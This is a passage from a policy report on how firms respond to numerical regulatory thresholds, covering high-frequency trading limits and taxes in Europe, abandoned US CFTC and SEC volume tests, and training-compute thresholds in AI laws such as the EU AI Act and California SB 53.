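Firms appear to have moved their orders into the exempt band. Aggarwal and colleagues found that the proportion of futures orders outside the band fell by 13 percentage points relative to similar stocks without futures, but the total order-to-trade ratio did not fall. Market depth did not change significantly. Judged by SEBI's aim of reducing the number of orders per trade, this was arbitrage.

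Moving orders closer to the market price may have done some good even though the ratio stayed the same, because such orders are more likely to result in a trade. The share of orders outside the band also fell by about 9 points in the ordinary share market, where no fee applied. Either firms ran the same programs in both markets or something other than the fee caused part of the shift.

A limit can work even if it raises no money. No trader had paid in Oslo, and revenue in Milan fell almost to zero because firms had changed their behavior. France's tax also raised nothing, but for different reasons.

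### Why the French tax on cancelled orders raised nothing

DGFiP's *Taxe sur les transactions financières* (2012), the French tax administration's official instruction, describes taxes on share purchases and on orders cancelled in high-frequency trading. The tax on cancelled orders applies when an automated system sends orders for the same security less than half a second apart. If a firm cancels or changes more than 80% of these orders in a day, it owes 0.01% of the value of the cancelled or changed orders above that 80% threshold. Market making is exempt, and the tax covers only firms that operate in France.

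The French tax on share purchases raised €766 million in 2013 and nearly €1.9 billion in 2022. The tax on cancelled orders has raised nothing, according to *visant à élargir l'assiette de la taxe sur les transactions financières* (Naegelen, 2023), a report for the National Assembly's finance committee. *Amendement n° I-CF1316* (Labaronne, 2018) cited a 2014 inspectorate report that put the yield below €100,000. Labaronne, a member of the Assembly, proposed the amendment to abolish the tax on cancelled orders, but it failed. The tax was still part of the French scheme after April 2025, according to AMAFI, a trade body for French financial firms.

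Naegelen's report, drawing on the Court of Auditors, gives three possible reasons for the yield of zero: the 80% limit may be too generous, market makers are exempt, and a firm can escape by trading from abroad. Labaronne added that firms could space their operations just over half a second apart, or keep cancellations just under 80% in a day. Some of these reasons explain the zero yield better than others.

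Naegelen gives the example of a trader who orders 100,000 shares and cancels all but 25,000 within a tenth of a second. The trader has cancelled 75%, which is under the French limit of 80%, and owes nothing. But 80% is a low figure for a fast trader. If every order either trades or is cancelled, cancelling 80% means sending five orders per trade. Oslo's limit of 70 orders per trade means cancelling 98.6%, and Milan's limit of 100 means cancelling 99%. The seven Milan firms above 100 would have been far over the French limit, so the limit alone cannot explain the absence of revenue.

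A taxable firm would have had good reason to stay just under the limits. If it sent orders worth €1 billion in a day and cancelled 95% of them, it would owe 0.01% of €150 million, or €15,000, against a maximum of €1,000 in Milan. Seven such days would raise more than the €100,000 in the inspectorate's report. But waiting half a second to cancel would be ruinous for a firm that pays to save 7 milliseconds, and cutting cancellations to 80% would mean leaving outdated prices for others to trade on. Slower firms could do either more easily. Labaronne gave no measurements, and the yield would be the same whether firms adjusted or the tax never covered them.

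The exemption for market makers probably removed most high-frequency traders' orders from the tax. Friederich and Payne cite data from the Nordic exchange group Nasdaq OMX in which market makers sent over 80% of these orders. If France was similar, about a fifth of the orders remained taxable and could still have produced some revenue.

The most convincing explanation is that the rule covered only firms operating in France. The Tax Policy Center, an American research group, observed when the package began in 2012 that few high-frequency traders operated there. Some could have left between the vote in February and the start in August, but firms that were already abroad did not need to change anything.

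Naegelen's report quotes a 2021 paper by Capelle-Blancard as saying that the tax merely moved harmful trading to other countries, but the report gives no data on any move. *La taxation des transactions financières* (Capelle-Blancard, 2024) explains more simply that the tax's terms are so loose that it raises no revenue. This explanation fits the evidence better. As far as anyone has documented, firms cut neither the activity nor the number used to measure it, because the tax hardly applied to them.

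Moving a trading desk to London does not avoid the tax on share purchases, because the tax applies to shares in large companies headquartered in France, wherever the buyer is. About half of the revenue comes from foreign investors. But the tax misses most fast trading because it applies only to a buyer's net position at the end of the day. A firm that buys 10,000 shares and sells them an hour later owes nothing. Capelle-Blancard estimates that only 15% of transactions are taxed.

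### Italy's tax on high-frequency trading

Italy's 2013 tax is harder to escape by moving. It is part of a transaction tax that applies to shares in Italian companies wherever the parties live and wherever they trade. The part for high-frequency trading charges 0.02% on the value of orders that algorithms generate, if a firm's daily ratio in one security exceeds 60%:

(cancelled orders + changed orders) ÷ (new orders + changed orders) > 60%

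A firm that enters 1,000 orders, changes 300 and cancels 600 has a ratio of 900 ÷ 1,300, or 69%, and is over the limit.

This formula closes the loophole that the German message count leaves for amendments. Amending an order and replacing it each add one to both the numerator and the denominator, so a firm gains nothing by switching between them. It has to leave more of its orders alone, make more trades or qualify for the market-maker exemption.

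It is unclear whether firms did any of these things. Naegelen puts the revenue of the whole Italian tax at about €500 million a year but gives no separate figure for the high-frequency part. Capelle-Blancard's 2015 study of Italy estimated the effect of the whole tax and found no lasting change in liquidity. The high-frequency charge started alongside the tax on share transfers, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects.

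The wider tax does provide evidence about avoidance. Its 2013 rate was 0.12% on exchanges and 0.22% on private deals between two parties. Capelle-Blancard found that private deals in Italian shares fell to about a fifth of their previous value over the following year, while those in German shares fell by less than 10%. A rise in exchange trading made up part of the difference. Traders responded strongly to the lower rate on exchanges.

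The tax also has a size threshold, covering only companies whose market value averaged more than €500 million in the previous November. Capelle-Blancard compared 28 companies below this value with 34 above it and found no significant jump in trading or spreads at the threshold. He considered manipulation very unlikely because moving a company's market value would be extremely expensive. Traders have much less control over that value than over how many orders they cancel.

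### Firms outside the EU

ESMA's 2021 review described a gap in EU law that resembles the French one. A firm that trades only on its own account may lose an exemption from authorisation when it crosses the EU's message-rate thresholds. But a firm based outside the EU that trades through direct electronic access needs no EU authorisation unless national law requires it, so the thresholds do not affect whether it needs a licence.

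Suppose a firm in Dublin and a firm in Chicago run identical programs. Each sends 10 messages a second in one share, on its own account, through the same member of the Frankfurt exchange. The Dublin firm needs authorisation and must keep special order records. Unless German law requires otherwise, the Chicago firm does not have to do either. It is still under some supervision, because MiFID II requires the member that provides access to check its clients and limit their orders.

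If the Dublin firm moved to Chicago to escape authorisation and kept trading in Frankfurt, that would be threshold arbitrage, since the risk to the Frankfurt market would be the same. A firm that was always in Chicago has not responded to the rule. ESMA's point about what the law allows is not evidence that firms have moved. As in France, the number of firms outside the rule is weak evidence of avoidance without a record of where they were before.

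### Did firms stay just below the German and EU message rates?

None of the evidence reviewed here shows whether firms bunched just below 75,000 messages a day or 2 messages a second. The Oslo, Milan and Mumbai studies cover other rules. ESMA tested the EU rates on data from before the rates existed, and the Deutsche Börse data cover too short a period around the start of the German Act.

ESMA and many respondents to its consultation reasonably predicted that firms would try to stay below a message-rate threshold. This was more likely in Germany than under the EU rule, because crossing the EU thresholds added little cost for most firms, while the German Act made some firms get a licence for the first time. A firm averaging 78,000 messages a day could avoid needing a licence by sending 4% fewer, or by amending some orders instead of replacing them. It would have much less to gain from breaking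 the rule, since trading without a licence was a crime and the exchange kept a record of every message.

Firms could also respond by using a slower connection. BaFin presumes that a firm is minimising delay only if it has a connection of 10 gigabits a second. A 200-byte message takes 0.16 microseconds to send at that speed and 1.6 microseconds at 1 gigabit a second. A firm that competes to be first might not accept the difference, but many others would hardly notice it. The slower line would remove the presumption, though BaFin could still find that the firm's set-up was meant to minimise delay. Both this response and the idea that firms left Germany because of the Act are predictions from incentives.

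An exchange could test for bunching with existing records. It could calculate each member's average over 250 trading days, as BaFin does, and compare how many members fell just below 75,000 before and after the rule. It could also check whether members near the limit had started to amend orders more often and delete them less, which would distinguish a change in counting from a real cut in messages.

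## Why did US regulators propose numerical tests and then abandon them?

Two US agencies proposed numerical tests that would have covered fast traders, but neither test took effect. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures markets, proposed counting the contracts a firm traded. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees markets in shares and bonds, proposed adding up a firm's trading in US government debt. Nobody knows how firms would have responded, but both agencies expected some firms to try to avoid the tests and designed defences against this.

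### From 420 firms to 120

In a statement printed with the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), Rostin Behnam, then a commissioner, traced the agency's interest in automated trading to two accidents. In the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, the prices of many US shares and share-index futures plunged and recovered very quickly. In 2012 a coding error cost Knight Capital, a trading firm, more than $460 million. In December 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. It would have required covered firms to set limits on their automated orders, test and monitor their software, and keep its source code available for inspection.

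The proposal defined these firms, which it called "AT Persons", by their characteristics. A firm already registered with the CFTC qualified if it traded by algorithm on a US futures exchange. An unregistered firm qualified, and would have had to register, if it traded by algorithm for its own account through direct electronic access. The CFTC estimated in *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016), a supplement to the proposal, that the definition would cover at most 420 firms.

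Commenters expected the rule to cover far more firms. The definition of algorithmic trading included software that only routes orders to an exchange, and many ordinary firms use such software. Access was "direct" if an order reached the exchange without first being "routed" through a clearing broker, and commenters could not tell what "routed" meant. The exchange operator CME warned that orders passing through a software vendor's system might count as direct, which would bring in thousands of firms. The Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds, calculated that the rule would cover at least 1,270 of the fund managers and advisers registered with the CFTC if half of them used execution algorithms. If each managed account counted separately, it expected "tens of thousands" of AT Persons.

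These commenters had a reason to give high estimates, since a high count was an argument against the rule. The CFTC nevertheless found their concerns persuasive, and in November 2016 it added a requirement that a firm trade an average of at least 20,000 contracts a day, for itself, its customers or both, to be covered. The average included every trading day in a half-year and all products on the electronic systems of all US futures exchanges. Using exchange records from the first half of 2016, the CFTC estimated that about 120 firms would meet the test. It warned that this estimate might be too low, because some records listed the broker instead of the firm behind the trade.

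Adding a volume test let the CFTC stop relying on the disputed definition of access. The supplement treated electronic orders as direct, except those a broker entered after receiving them orally or in writing from an unaffiliated person. The volume test would exclude the small firms that this broad definition covered. The CFTC also avoided listing types of connection, which new technology could have made obsolete.

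### Why the CFTC counted contracts

The CFTC looked at the order lifetimes and message counts that ESMA had considered but used neither. ESMA was trying to identify a trading technique, whereas the CFTC wanted larger firms to meet high standards of testing and risk control whatever their strategy. It reasoned that completed trades matter most because they set prices and transfer risk. A firm could easily calculate its own trading volume, and the CFTC could check the result against data it already received.

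Reducing volume also costs a firm more than reducing messages, because it can send fewer messages and still make the same trades, but it can only cut volume by giving up trades. Suppose a firm averages 21,000 contracts a day and earns 50 cents on each (an invented figure). To stay under the threshold, it would have to give up a little over 1,000 contracts a day, or about $125,000 a year in earnings. That sum is A, the cost of avoidance, in the condition given earlier.

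A firm could lower its count by trading larger contracts, because the test counted every contract as one, whatever its size. If an exchange listed futures on the same index in two sizes, one ten times the other, a firm could trade 3,000 large contracts instead of 30,000 small ones and take the same risk. The CFTC chose a single count to keep the calculation simple, though it asked the public whether to weight some trades differently.

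Under averaging, as under Germany's rule, a firm could trade heavily on a few days and stay below the threshold. The CFTC asked whether it should average only over the days a firm traded, which would have closed this gap but also covered firms with one busy day.

The more basic weakness is that trading volume is a poor guide to the accidents the rule was meant to prevent. Even a small firm can run a faulty program that floods an exchange with orders that never trade. Some commenters similarly argued that even a small volume of trading could endanger the market. The CFTC responded by proposing that brokers apply risk controls to all electronic orders that did not come from an AT Person. A firm below 20,000 contracts would have escaped registration, testing and record-keeping, but its orders would still have passed through risk controls. Arbitrage would therefore have done less harm here than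 at a threshold below which no rule applies.

### Defences against splitting and dipping

Commenters also objected that firms could change their trading to "game" any numerical measure. The CFTC responded mainly by counting together the volume of all companies under common control. If a group reached 20,000 contracts, enough of its companies had to register to bring the combined volume of the rest below the threshold.

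This would have stopped a group from avoiding registration simply by splitting its trading between sister companies, but it allowed the group to choose which company registered. For example, three sister companies might trade 9,000, 8,000 and 7,000 contracts a day, all by algorithm, directly and for their own accounts. Their total of 24,000 would require one of them to register. If the smallest did so, the other two would trade 17,000 between them and would not have to register.

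The supplement also contained an anti-evasion clause, which barred anyone from trading through multiple entities to avoid registration or AT Person status. The CFTC gave the examples of a trader who uses several shell companies that each stay below the threshold, and a trader who uses one company for part of the year, closes it and continues through a new one. The second method works because volume is averaged over six months. A company that trades 30,000 contracts a day from January to March and then stops averages about 15,000 over the half-year, and so does a successor that trades the same amount from April to June.

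Counting affiliates together should catch most such arrangements, and the CFTC would have needed to prove only that one person controlled the companies. The clause was a backstop for cases where control was hidden or hard to prove, but it required proof of purpose. Both approaches depended on knowing who was behind each trade, which the agency's records did not always show.

The last safeguard covered firms that crossed the threshold and then dropped back. An AT Person could shed that status only after two consecutive half-years below 20,000 contracts, so a firm gained nothing by cutting its volume for a few months. Germany's rule had no such delay, and France's 2019 headcount reform delayed entry by five years instead of exit. Delaying entry encourages firms to hover around a threshold, while delaying exit gives firms that have never crossed it a stronger reason to stay below, because a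 single crossing binds them for longer.

None of these defences ever faced a real firm, because the CFTC never made the proposal final.

### Why the CFTC withdrew the rule

In June 2020 the CFTC, by then with a different majority, voted three to two to withdraw the 2015 proposal and the 2016 supplement. It rejected registering firms because of how they traded, even though they held no customer money, as well as obtaining source code without a subpoena and prescribing particular risk controls. It did not cite gaming or the 20,000-contract threshold as a reason. Commenters on the supplement had called it too prescriptive and too expensive for its benefits, and some feared overlapping controls.

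Heath Tarbert, the CFTC's chairman, argued that the rule would have frozen a list of controls drawn up in 2015, even though futures volumes had since grown by more than 50%. With that growth, a firm that averaged 13,500 contracts a day in 2015 would have passed the threshold of 20,000 by 2020 without gaining market share. The supplement had no mechanism for adjusting the threshold, and the CFTC had asked whether any future change should need a full public consultation.

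At the same time, the CFTC proposed three Electronic Trading Risk Principles, which put duties on exchanges:

- adopt rules to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions linked to electronic trading;
- apply risk controls to all electronic orders before they can trade;
- notify the CFTC promptly of any significant disruption.

An exchange would comply if its rules and controls were, by an objective standard, "reasonably designed" for these aims, and the commissioners would have the final say.

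Under this approach the CFTC does not need to define a high-frequency trader or an AT Person, because it already licenses the exchanges, which receive every electronic order. A trader cannot escape by staying small or slow, or by splitting itself up. However, the exchanges use numerical tests too, including message limits and penalties for sending too many messages per trade. In autumn 2019, the data generated by trading in Eurodollar futures, which track dollar interest rates, reportedly rose tenfold. CME raised its penalties for exceeding message thresholds and cut off repeat offenders. Traders can still try to stay just under such limits, as in Oslo and Milan. An exchange sees every message and can change its limits without years of federal rulemaking, though it also earns fees from the firms it has to restrain.

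Behnam voted against both the withdrawal and the new principles. He pointed out that the principles took up three sentences, compared with more than six pages of rule text in the 2015 proposal. Because the CFTC itself had said that exchanges were probably already doing most of what the principles required, he thought the principles changed nothing for the present. But key terms such as "market disruption" were undefined, which left the agency free to apply the principles differently after the next accident and punish exchanges that had thought they were complying. Brian Quintenz, who voted for the principles, agreed that they only codified existing practice but considered that a strength, because exchanges and firms already had good reasons to control the risks.

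Behnam also argued that requiring pre-trade controls, including message limits, could well have prevented the Eurodollar episode. This is plausible but hard to prove. The exchange already had message thresholds and penalties, so a rule that only required them would have added little, but a rule that blocked messages above a limit might have worked.

Dan Berkovitz, the other dissenter, supported putting the principles out for comment but opposed the withdrawal. He conceded that parts of Regulation AT "may have been a bridge too far", but thought its attempt to locate the sources of risk was worth keeping. His best argument was that the CFTC already had a principles-based rule requiring exchanges to control the risk of disruption, and if the agency needed a new rule to clarify it, the existing principles were not detailed enough. That is a fair criticism of the new principles, but it does not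 show that the CFTC should have gone back to its proposal to register traders by volume.

### The SEC's $25 billion test

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires securities dealers to register with the SEC. It defines a dealer as someone in the business of buying and selling securities for their own account, but its "trader exception" excludes people who do so "not as a part of a regular business". By 2022 many fast firms that traded with their own money were unregistered, although such firms accounted for about 61% of trading on the electronic platforms where dealers trade US Treasury securities with each other. Many of the firms that traded shares had registered anyway, because only registered firms can join a stock exchange. Treasuries trade elsewhere, so firms trading only Treasuries had no such incentive.

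The SEC's *Further Definition of "As a Part of a Regular Business"* (March 2022) proposed two ways a firm could qualify as a dealer. Under the first, a firm would be a dealer if its routine trading had the effect of supplying liquidity to others. Three trading patterns would meet this test: buying and selling roughly equal amounts of similar securities in a day, keeping offers to both buy and sell at or near the best prices, and earning revenue mainly from the bid-ask spread or from rewards that trading venues pay for supplying liquidity.

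The SEC also proposed a numerical test, which applied only to Treasuries. A firm that traded more than $25 billion of them in each of four of the previous six calendar months would be a dealer, whether or not it fitted any of the three patterns. The SEC limited the test to this market because it saw the greatest need there and because every other market would have required a separate analysis.

The SEC took the figure from trading records. In July 2021, 174 active participants in the Treasury market did not belong to FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body. The SEC used non-membership as a rough sign that a firm had not registered. Of the 174, 46 traded at least $25 billion that month. In the SEC's data, 22 of these were classed as proprietary trading firms and 20 as dealers, some of which might have been banks that report to other regulators.

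The SEC chose four months out of six to spare firms that had one or two unusually busy months. But a test that counts months is easier to avoid than one that uses an average. A firm that alternated between $60 billion one month and $24 billion the next would trade $252 billion in half a year and stay outside the test, because only three of any six months would be above the limit. Another firm that traded $26 billion in each of four months and nothing in the other two would meet the test with $104 billion. The SEC asked commenters whether firms would trade below the threshold to avoid registration, and whether the threshold should change with the market.

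Its rules against splitting trading among entities to stay below a threshold resembled the CFTC's. A firm's "own account" would include the accounts of companies it controlled and of companies under common control with it. Funds that a single adviser ran in parallel, with the same strategy and positions, would also have to combine their trading. As under the CFTC's rule, a group could register one company, and that company's trading would then not count toward the others' totals.

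The SEC also said that a firm which met none of the tests might still be a dealer under older court decisions and SEC interpretations. Crossing $25 billion would therefore have been enough to make a firm a dealer, but not necessary. This weakens the incentive to stay just under a number, because a firm that does so cannot be sure it has avoided dealer status. It also removes some of the certainty that makes a bright line attractive to firms.

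### Why the SEC dropped the number

*SEC Expands "Dealer" Definition to Capture Liquidity Providers* (K&L Gates, 2024) reports that the SEC adopted a final rule by three votes to two on 6 February 2024. The rule contained no volume test. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, had supported the proposed volume threshold, but most commenters on it wanted it removed. They called it arbitrary, too low for such a large market and unclear about how to measure trading. Their main objection was that volume cannot distinguish a dealer from a trader who just trades a lot.

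In *Further Definition of "As a Part of a Regular Business"* (2024), the SEC said the proposed numerical test was unnecessary because the descriptive tests and existing precedent would identify the right firms. It did not say that firms would have gamed the number. It also dropped the descriptive test for roughly equal purchases and sales in a day, leaving the two about two-sided offers and sources of revenue. The one numerical threshold it kept exempted anyone with less than $50 million in assets. Some commenters called that figure arbitrary too, and the SEC replied that it matched an established line between retail and institutional accounts.

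The two agencies met opposite complaints partly because they used numbers differently. Under the CFTC's supplement, a firm had to meet both the description and the number, so adding the number cut the estimate of covered firms from 420 to 120. Under the SEC's proposal, meeting either was enough, so the number could only add firms. Trade bodies whose members the SEC's number might have covered wanted it removed. The SEC's design was harder to avoid, since a firm that cut its Treasury trading below $25 billion could still count as a dealer because of how it traded. ESMA had faced the same choice when respondents asked it to cover only firms that met both of its tests.

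The final rule also dropped the proposal to add up trading across affiliates. Asset managers had complained that this would combine one fund's purchases with the sales of another fund connected to it only by a shared adviser. The SEC instead adopted an anti-evasion clause, which barred people from avoiding registration by trading indirectly or by "disaggregating accounts". The SEC said the second part was aimed at people who spread the same level of activity across several entities, not at those who reduced or changed their activity. This is almost exactly the distinction between threshold arbitrage and trading less. But the clause would have put the burden on the SEC to show that a firm had split its accounts to evade the rule, whereas the 2022 proposal would have required it to show only common control.

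### The Texas ruling

The descriptive tests did not last either. Industry groups, including some that represented private funds, sued within weeks. On 21 November 2024 Judge Reed O'Connor of the federal district court for the Northern District of Texas vacated the rule, according to McDermott's *SEC's Dealer Rule Vacated*. He held that the SEC had exceeded its authority and that the rule was "untethered from the text, history, and structure" of the 1934 Act. He struck down the whole rule, not only its application to private funds, because adopting it was "in excess of statutory authority", according to the order quoted in FindKnowDo's *US District Court Strikes Down SEC "Dealer Rule"*.

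The court objected to how far the SEC had stretched the word "dealer", and using a descriptive test instead of a numerical one did not protect the agency from that objection. The numerical test would probably have done no better, since it could have made a firm a dealer on trading volume alone.

The SEC appealed on 17 January 2025, according to Baker McKenzie's *The SEC's Strategic Retreat* (2025). It dropped the appeal a month later, after a change of administration. *SEC Withdraws Appeal of Court Decision to Vacate Its Dealer Rules* (Wink, Culhaci and Behar, 2025) connects the withdrawal to a wider move away from regulating digital assets through enforcement, since the rule would also have covered some crypto trading. According to Mondaq's *Revisiting the SEC's Attempted Expansion of the Dealer Definition* (2025), the rule was still unenforceable in August 2025, and any large expansion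 of the definition might need an act of Congress. An unregistered firm that trades more than $25 billion of Treasuries a month can therefore rely on the trader exception, as it could before 2022, unless the SEC persuades a court, in a case against that firm, that its trading is a regular business.

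## Which AI rules use a numerical threshold, and what follows from crossing it?

Lawmakers were writing numerical thresholds into AI rules around the time the SEC dropped its $25 billion test. The EU, South Korea and three US states now use training compute to decide which models to regulate. Unlike Germany's High-frequency Trading Act, none of these laws requires developers to get a licence. Crossing a threshold brings duties to notify, test, publish and report. The most demanding duties begin at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and burden small developers most.

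| Rule | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | What starts at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP (guideline) | In force | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | In force | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP; more above $500 million revenue | In force | Transparency and incident reports; safety framework for large firms |
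| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Starts January 2027 | As in California, plus a filing and a fee for large firms |
| Illinois SB 315 | Modelled on California and New York | Starts January 2027 | As in California, plus yearly audits from 2028 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP | In force | Risk assessment and incident management |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP; 10^23 for biological models | Revoked in 2025 | Reports to the federal government |

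### The EU's two thresholds

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Act gives no compute figure for that category, so the European Commission supplied one in guidelines. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. An earlier draft set the figure at 10^22, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The guidelines do not bind courts, and they allow exceptions for narrow models above the figure and versatile models below it.

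The Act calls the company that puts such a model on the EU market its provider. The provider must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Providers that release a model under a free and open licence are exempt from the documentation duties and do not need a representative. A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

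The second threshold is in the law itself. Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches the most advanced models, and the Act therefore treats it as posing "systemic risk". The provider can contest this classification, and the Commission can also apply it to models below the threshold.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and assess and reduce risks at EU level. It must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and the machines it runs on against theft. The exemptions for open models end at the same threshold, so crossing it adds more duties for their developers than for others, because they take on the ordinary paperwork as well as the systemic-risk duties.

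### Enforcement since August 2026

These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, order a provider to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Refusing a request for information is enough for a fine, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

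The maximum fine is €15 million for providers with a turnover of up to €500 million, and 3% of turnover for larger ones, which comes to €300 million at a turnover of €10 billion. For a company that takes in €50 million a year, the €15 million cap is 30% of turnover. The possible penalty is therefore heaviest, in proportion to size, for the smallest providers, though the Commission does not have to impose the maximum.

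The European Commission calls talks with providers its "first tool of choice" and says it may use the new powers if talks are not enough. Most of the relevant providers have signed a code of practice that sets out how to comply. The Commission also has few people for the work, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the Commission have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A large maximum fine deters evasion less when few people are checking for it.

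### 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in three US states

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a general model with more than 10^26 operations. If the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" with heavier duties.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, including its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers must report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. They may not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers.

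A large developer must also write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer must review the framework every year, summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models, normally every three months.

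The penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large developers. A company with $200 million in revenue that trains a model above 10^26 operations has a duty to publish and to report, but the law sets no civil penalty for ignoring either duty. Crossing the compute threshold alone therefore adds very little burden in California, and most of the burden falls on companies that have also crossed the revenue threshold.

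New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same two numbers, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share of the regulator's running costs. This is closer to a licence than anything else in force or about to take effect, but the statement covers only matters such as owners, addresses and contacts, so the developer doesn't have to pass a test. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) lists a penalty of $1,000 for each day a company fails to file, or $365,000 over a year.

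The original New York law was stricter. It defined large developers by their compute and set penalties of $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California's bill also began with a maximum penalty of $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Since the switch to revenue, a start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sells very little can train a model far above 10^26 and owe only the lighter duties, even though the model's risk does not depend on the company's sales. California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and said that more legislation might then be necessary.

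Illinois followed in July 2026. Its law goes further than those of the other two states by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), that duty and the duty to have a safety framework both start in January 2028. The firm considers the three laws a de facto national standard because developers of advanced models will operate in these states anyway. A developer would gain little by leaving one of the three states.

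Congress may replace all three state laws. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) reported on a House proposal in June, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft in September that would also override state laws. A federal power to block a release would give developers far more reason to stay outside the law's scope than any of the state duties.

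### South Korea and the US federal government

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Its enforcement decree applies the Act's safety duties to systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. Developers of these systems must assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life and maintain a way of managing incidents. The Act's administrative fines are capped at 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. Legal work to avoid the threshold would cost a developer more than the maximum fine.

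President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold in any government's rules. It required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data, to inform the government and share their safety testing. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025. A June 2026 order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government early access to top models, but the framework's scope is not public, and The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about it. This secrecy keeps developers from arranging their work around a threshold, if there is one, but it also keeps them from knowing in advance whether a model is covered.

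### Where the numbers came from

The legal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives reasons for using compute besides its link with capability and the ease of estimating it in advance. Developers cannot train a model without compute, regulators can verify afterwards how much was used, and its cost keeps universities and small companies out of scope. Because compute is only a proxy, the article recommends using a threshold as a first filter and having a way to update it.

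The European Commission explains its threshold of 10^25 FLOP as a figure meant to capture the most advanced models. The largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, took an estimated 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The EU threshold was a fifth of that, so it covered models that already existed. The American threshold of 10^26 was twice Gemini Ultra's estimated total, so it would cover only the next generation. The 10^23 guideline is the amount of computation developers typically use to train a model with a billion parameters, the internal values that training adjusts.

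Fixed thresholds go out of date quickly in AI. Training compute for leading models has grown four- or fivefold every year, whereas futures volumes grew by about half while the CFTC was considering its threshold. Article 51 therefore obliges the Commission to amend the 10^25 figure when technology requires it. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's plans. Two months later, the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and national governments had urged one, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). In California, the Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that a definition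 will cover them, and whether outsiders can check. Only the legislature can change the definitions.

### What a run of that size costs

*What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, calculates the cost of reaching each threshold. Clark assumed that training would use Nvidia's H100 chips, which can perform about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second, at 40% of that capacity. A run of 10^25 FLOP then takes 3.47 million chip-hours, which cost $6.9 million at $2 an hour. Clark multiplied this by 1.5 to allow for bugs and failed attempts.

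| Training compute | Estimated cost of chip time, 2024 |
|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | $0.1 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | $10.4 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | $104 million |

The first row applies Clark's method to the EU guideline. The European Commission's 2025 estimate for 10^25 is higher, at tens of millions. A figure that includes staff or hardware purchases would exceed the rental price of chips for one run.

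Chips have improved since 2024, and one projection of computing growth assumes they become 1.65 times as efficient each year. If a chip-hour still cost $2, this improvement would cut Clark's figures to about a quarter by the end of 2026, or $2.6 million for 10^25 and $26 million for 10^26. Newer chips rent for more, so the true cost is probably between these figures and Clark's. Either way, many companies can afford to cross the EU's threshold. Clark predicted this in 2024 and expected the EU to end up regulating far more companies than it had planned.

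### How many models are above the thresholds?

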